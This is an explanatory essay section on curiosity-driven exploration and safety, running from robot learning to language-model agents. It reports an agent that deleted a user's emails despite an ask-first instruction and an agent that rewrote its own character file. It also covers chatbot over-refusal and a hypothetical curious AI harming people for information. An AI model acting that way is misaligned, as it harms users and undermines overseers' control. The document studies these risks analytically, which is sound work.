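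Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it has no safety guarantee when it pursues reward by itself, because it can still make a wrong prediction and destroy itself. A mentor who only blocked dangerous actions would interfere less, but would have to recognise every danger. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them, and might not recognise the danger if a robot proposed one.

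### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own choices safer too. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 80%, 16% and 4%. Pulling a lever is worth 0.9 in the first and third models and 0 in the second. Leaving it alone is worth 0.5 in all three. Pulling is worth about 0.76 on average, so an ordinary learner pulls. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models and leaves the lever alone, because pulling is worth 0 in the second. With β = 0.7, it considers only the first model and pulls.

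This agent also has a mentor, and asks for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own cautious plan. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. In addition, for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, a high enough β guarantees that the agent is very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it, even if the designers never thought of the event.

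That would be valuable for harms missing from a robot's cost signal, but the guarantee applies equally to accidents and useful discoveries, so it also discourages harmless new behaviour. It no longer applies once the event has happened, for instance after the mentor has dropped a pan. It also requires the set of models to include a true model of the world, and a set broad enough to make that likely would take far too much computation for a real robot.

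### How often does a learner have to ask?

If a robot must ask about every action, it never becomes independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that tries to maximise

chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × … × μ_T

where μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The learner gets no feedback unless it asks. It relies on "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor would choose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the situations.

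Their first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose all possible situations lie on a line divided into 30,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the next section. A learner that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 29,000 sections. About half the guesses are wrong, which gives roughly 483,000 risky steps. With L = 1, each risky step in the researchers' construction has an average 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the learner has about a 2% chance of surviving.

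The learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough for standard methods to learn. The learner then follows a policy that fits the mentor's answers so far, and asks for help whenever the situation is too different from earlier ones. As the number of steps grows, both its added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help tend to zero.

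But progress can be extremely slow. If one number describes each situation, halving the proved limit on the extra risk takes roughly eight times as many steps. If each situation takes 14 numbers to describe, such as the angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm, halving the limit takes about 500 million times as many steps. These are worst-case limits, and a real arm might do much better.

Later work added rewards and lasting consequences. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proved a limit on the reward lost by a learner that can ask for help in a world with traps, but only for a finite number of possible worlds, each with a finite number of states. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with infinitely many states and no resets, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while the learner asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. This is close to the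 situation of a home robot, which never meets exactly the same state twice.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor but gives the learner a safe way to do nothing. At each step, the learner either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. The policy can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It works in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. The proposed algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and abstains wherever its data show that acting does harm. Over time, its average loss compared with the best choices tends to zero.

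Caution does not help a learner if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose it faces 1,000 such decisions, and an untested policy is equally likely to earn 1 each time or lose 999 each time. Testing the policy once risks losing 999, and never testing it risks missing out on 1,000, so both choices have an expected loss of about 500. The region where the learner can act safely has to begin somewhere people already know to be good.

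### Do these results matter for real robots?

A delivery robot does not need to be optimal in a world where the tenth trip down a staircase brings a huge reward. Designers can accept a good policy that leaves some actions untried, which the theorem does not rule out. SafeOpt, for example, is measured only against the best setting it can safely reach.

It also gives no timescale. A robot that tries something risky 100 times a day makes 365,000 attempts in ten years. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot, the total risk over that period is about 31%. At one in 100 million, it is less than 0.4%, and the robot will probably wear out first. The actual danger depends on the risk per attempt, which has to be measured because the theory cannot supply it.

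Still, a robot can end up trying everything even if it isn't aiming for optimality. Suppose it picks one of ten commands at random on 5% of steps and never reduces that share. In any situation that keeps coming up, it will carry out a particular sequence of three commands at random about once in every 8 million opportunities. If that sequence sends it down the stairs, it will eventually fall. Reducing the random share over time could let the robot avoid ever falling, but only if the chances of a fatal sequence, added up over all opportunities, had a finite sum.

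A safety filter can let a learner explore without being destroyed. To the learner, the filter is part of the world, so a filter that never fails makes destruction inaccessible, however often the learner proposes fatal actions. If the filter has even a small fixed probability of missing a fatal action, destruction remains accessible and the theorem still applies.

Cohen and colleagues' result therefore rules out any learner that starts with no outside knowledge, eventually finds the best behaviour in any world, and is sure of surviving in a dangerous one. More computing power would not change this, because the proof already allows unlimited computation. A robot that has to survive needs a mentor, a known safe region or reliable physical protection, and its designers have to accept that it may never discover some of the best things it could do.

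## What does the robot evidence imply for more general learners?

Much of the damage that exploration does to robots has no equivalent in software. A learner that exists only as software has no cables to snap, and an engineer can restart it from a saved copy after a crash. But it can still harm people if it has access to an email account, a company's files or a credit card.

Several kinds of software now choose part of their experience. Some language models receive a reward for novelty during training. Some agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other programs, work for hours without a task. Researchers are also developing open-ended systems, which would keep producing new things indefinitely.

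### Rewarding surprise in language models

Language models learn mathematics partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Models trained this way often settle early on a few familiar lines of reasoning and stop producing others.

To prevent this, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a reward for answers that the model itself considered unlikely:

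surprise = −(1/T) Σ log(probability of each token)

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. The surprise is about 0.1 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if each had a probability of 0.01.

The trouble is that nonsense is more surprising than good reasoning. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward r for correctness:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × surprise)

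A larger κ lowers the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω usually shrinks during training. The table's example uses r = 1 for a correct answer, r = −1 for a wrong one, κ = 3, and α = ω = 1.

| Answer | Surprise | Total without the cap | Total with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
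| Wrong and nonsensical | 4.6 | 3.6 | −0.67 |

The cap ensures that every correct answer earns more reward than any wrong one. Without it, nonsense earns more than three times as much as a familiar correct answer. Even with the cap, nonsense is penalized less than a confident mistake, which Dai and colleagues consider useful because confident mistakes are a sign of overfitting. But if the model never solves a problem, it never receives the higher reward for a correct answer, so the bonus could still encourage nonsense.

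On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the method scored about 3 points higher than standard training. A second version trains several estimators to predict an answer's score and rewards the model for answers on which they disagree. This resembles ensemble disagreement in robots, except that a robot's ensemble predicts what will happen next.

Other researchers limit the bonus in different ways. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that giving it too often encourages aimless exploration, so its method caps the total and ignores irrelevant text, such as computer code in a mathematics task without tools. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty that stops a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the reward. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) applies random network distillation to each complete answer instead of to every token.

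The safest version of the novelty bonus may be the one in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which gives the bonus only for answers that a checker has confirmed are correct. It measures surprise with a frozen earlier copy of the model, so the standard for novelty doesn't change during training. This works well in mathematics, but an agent that explores a company's network has no such checker.

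### Are language-model agents curious?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current agents do not explore out of curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed artificial curiosity in 1991, co-wrote the paper. It points out that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the model can try varied actions and read the results, but the function that turns text into predictions does not change.

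In their view, a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what happens, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it learned after the original text has left its working memory. An open-ended agent must also choose what to investigate. For example, an agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, but a curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

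Amayuelas and colleagues also object that methods like that of Dai and colleagues measure the model's surprise at its own words, which may not reflect what it knows about the world. This matters for safety because the damage-seeking argument requires both a curiosity reward and surroundings that the learner can harm. A model trained on mathematics with a curiosity reward has no such surroundings, and most working agents, which do have them, are not given a curiosity reward. Novelty training might change how a model later behaves as an agent, but scores on mathematics problems can't show whether it does.

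### Thirteen agents on an island

Agents can explore a great deal without a curiosity reward. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents behaved consistently across models and runs when they operated continuously with a lasting memory and no assigned task. The paper suggests that these tendencies could matter when a deployed agent is idle, has an unclear task or is recovering from an error.

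Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran a more detailed experiment on a simulated island with raised platforms, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. They gave 13 agents, all using the model Claude Opus 4.7, 30 hours each. Each agent received every object's position as text, and could move, jump, stop, pick things up, and place or throw them. The first message it received was just "Begin", and a program told it to continue whenever it stopped.

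Every hour, the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its working memory but kept its files. One file described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, so the agents had some encouragement to explore even though they had no task.

The agents built towers, climbed to high places, drew shapes with the cubes, and invented a bowling game with the rock as the ball. They also ran experiments and recorded the results in their files. The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared its performance with that of 13 agents that had never been on the island.

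| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

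The model's weights never changed, so what the agents learned must have been stored in their written notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes. Almost all the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks did not change.

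Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it during a jump. The designers had not known their simulator allowed this. Without its notes on the technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the peak. The discovery was harmless on the island, but in a company's computer system, an ability the designers don't know about may be a security vulnerability.

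### Which robot problems reappear?

| Problem in robots | Possible counterpart in software | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction by noise | Nonsense that earns a novelty reward | A recognised risk that designers guard against |
| Attraction to physical limits | Repeated testing of permissions and security barriers | Only an analogy |
| Avoidance caused by penalties | Giving up harmless actions | Similar behaviour with other causes |
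| Harm missing from the stated cost | Damage that no active instruction forbids | Incidents with agents that were not rewarded for curiosity |

Of the problems seen in robots, distraction has the closest counterpart in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same attraction to random events. A language model produces its own randomness, like the maze agent that could change the television channel. Designers' use of caps and filters shows that they take the problem seriously, but not how often a model without these protections would get stuck.

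The island agents sometimes looked stuck too. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. This was not a distraction trap in the robot sense, because the agent chose a new subject each time and earned no reward for surprise.

The iCub returned to its cable limits because it could not predict what would happen there. An agent rewarded for prediction error might keep sending requests that a security system blocks, if the replies varied in ways it couldn't predict. The mechanism would be the same, but the robot result doesn't show how strong the effect would be in software, where a blocked request usually returns the same error message.

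Penalties made Huang and colleagues' robot hand avoid all contact with a block. Similarly, chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests often refuse some harmless ones, although this doesn't come from exploration. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) produces avoidance on purpose by turning a novelty signal into a penalty, so that a system choosing among several answers stays away from unfamiliar ones that its scoring model might rate too highly.

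On the island, agents avoided useful actions even when there was no penalty for taking them. One agent falsely wrote in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one in its 30 hours or in the later tests. A false note can last longer than a robot's bad estimate, because an agent that believes the note has no reason to check it.

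Agents can also cause harm when they lose a safety instruction. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, that began deleting a user's emails even though the user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the contents and dropped this instruction. The user could not stop the agent remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its character. The user noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

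A robot's cost signal usually comes from separate code, so it can't vanish this way. The email agent's limit was only one sentence among many. A program outside the agent that holds every deletion until the user approves it would work like a robot's safety filter. Similarly, the island agents' character file only told them in words not to modify it. Locking the file would have been a firmer limit. Neither OpenClaw incident involved a curiosity reward, so they are evidence about unreliable limits, not self-directed exploration.

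### What a restart cannot undo

When an island agent threw its ring into the ocean, the ring came back at the start of the next hour. But restarting a software agent can't unsend a real email, reverse a purchase from a seller who refuses refunds, or recover a deleted file that nobody backed up. These are irrecoverable states for a software agent, even though the agent itself is undamaged.

A software agent can restart within seconds while somebody else bears the loss, which may remove a reason for caution, as quick repairs can for a robot. Cohen and colleagues' curiosity theorem also applies to software. A learner that must eventually try everything would send private records to a stranger at some point, unless a permission system made that impossible. But current language-model agents do not aim for the kind of optimality that the theorem requires.

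Running many copies of an agent also multiplies its rare mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of deleting something important. One copy would do this about once every 274 years, but 10,000 copies together would do it about once every ten days. Because the copies share weights, they may also fail in the same situation at the same time.

Prior knowledge is the main advantage of these agents over robots that start from nothing. A language model does not have to delete a file to learn what deleting does. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a phone agent that uses this advantage. When the agent is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it looks up information instead of trying a risky experiment, then writes a summary card for later use. General knowledge can still be wrong about a particular system, as it was for the models that chose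 unsafe places for a robot's clamp to grip.

### Do open-ended systems need their own safety research?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended systems have special safety problems because what the designer hopes for, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue can differ. Its main example is evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction yet produced human intelligence and people who use birth control.

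The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning usually describes the goal, but in an open-ended system it is a guess about what will eventually lead to good results, so it is harder to correct. Curiosity rewards are guesses of this kind. For example, when engineers rewarded the iCub robot for learning about its movements, it began touching the table.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build weapons. In the other, a central agency controls all research, which is safer but greatly slows progress. They don't claim to know the right balance. They also see a benefit in agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them, as people have by valuing love and justice as well as reproduction. But an agent that can outgrow a bad objective might also outgrow a safe one.

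In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that AI cannot greatly surpass people without open-endedness, and that large pretrained models may have put a general open-ended system within reach. They accept that such systems bring notable new risks. They want researchers to develop safety and open-endedness together, because the remedies may depend on how the system works. They consider solving the safety problems a minimum requirement for a system worth building.

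Sheth and colleagues define open-endedness by two conditions. First, however much an observer has learned, the system will later produce things that are harder for that observer to predict. Second, those things must be learnable, meaning that they become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the system's history. For example, after seeing ten inventions, an observer might have a prediction error of 2 for the eleventh and 5 for the fiftieth. After seeing 40, the observer's error for the fiftieth might fall to 3. Television static doesn't meet the second condition because watching more of it doesn't make it easier to predict.

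Under this definition, a safety test can go out of date, as it can for a curious robot. Inspectors may correctly find the first 40 inventions safe and still have little basis for judging the fiftieth. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety work has to come before further development and large-scale deployment, and that oversight has to continue as the system changes.

Their argument for continued testing is sound, but unpredictability alone does not make a system dangerous. The danger depends on what the system's products can do. A program that invents ever stranger chess puzzles could satisfy the definition and harm nobody, as long as it could only print puzzles. The OpenClaw incidents are also inconclusive, since those agents were not fully open-ended and Sheth and colleagues present the incidents only as early signs.

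The two groups differ mainly on timing, and experiments like the one on the island reduce that difference because researchers can build an exploring agent without deploying it. Cloos and colleagues kept their agent off the internet and recorded everything it did. They recommend similar playgrounds for future agents, with extra monitoring, and advise against letting agents improvise on roads or in factories. But researchers cannot learn from a playground what an agent would do with a real bank account, or what it would discover if it ran for more than thirty hours.

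### Would a curious AI protect people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has argued that curiosity could itself make AI safe. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He returned to the idea in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to Huxiu's Chinese account of the interview, *Musk on Superintelligence and Embodied Intelligence* (2026), he reasoned that a curious AI would learn more from a human society spread over several planets than from a dead universe.

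This argument has some force. Dead people provide no new information, so an AI that still had much to learn from them would lose something by killing them. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents avoid traps that they can predict for a similar reason. But the AI would only have a reason to keep a source of information, and a few thousand captives might be enough.

An agent can also want to study something without wanting it to do well. In his blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a comparison group. The robots in earlier experiments showed the same pattern on a small scale. They explored objects by biting, pushing and dropping them, and their intrinsic rewards did not depend on the objects' condition afterwards.

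Suppose an AI earns 1 point for each bit of information it gains. Watching a village without interfering gives 1 bit a day for 1,000 days, after which there is nothing new to learn. Experiments that destroy the village give 50 bits a day for 30 days. The experiments earn 1,500 points and watching earns 1,000, so the AI destroys the village to gain more information.

The outcome also depends on how designers define curiosity. A reward for prediction error could draw the AI to random noise instead of people. A reward for learning progress or information gain fades as the AI comes to understand people. A reward for empowerment gives the AI a reason to control them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* objects more generally that humans would be nowhere near the best way to maximise any concrete measure of truth-seeking. This objection is strongest against an AI that pursues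 one measure without limit, and weaker against one that also has other values.

An AI might not be interested in the same things as people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference in current models. Alexander also doubts that training could reliably produce the intended form of curiosity, since many different goals would lead to the same curious behaviour during tests.

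According to Ifeng's *Musk Makes a Startling Prediction* (2026), Musk expects AI to have little interest in controlling people, just as people usually leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. But people have cleared those forests and used chimpanzees in medical experiments. Curiosity motivated some of that research, and the protection chimpanzees now have comes largely from laws and concern for their welfare.

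None of this makes curiosity a bad trait in an AI. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal but objects to making it the whole safety plan. He advises starting with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI that valued only curiosity would have no reason to obey.
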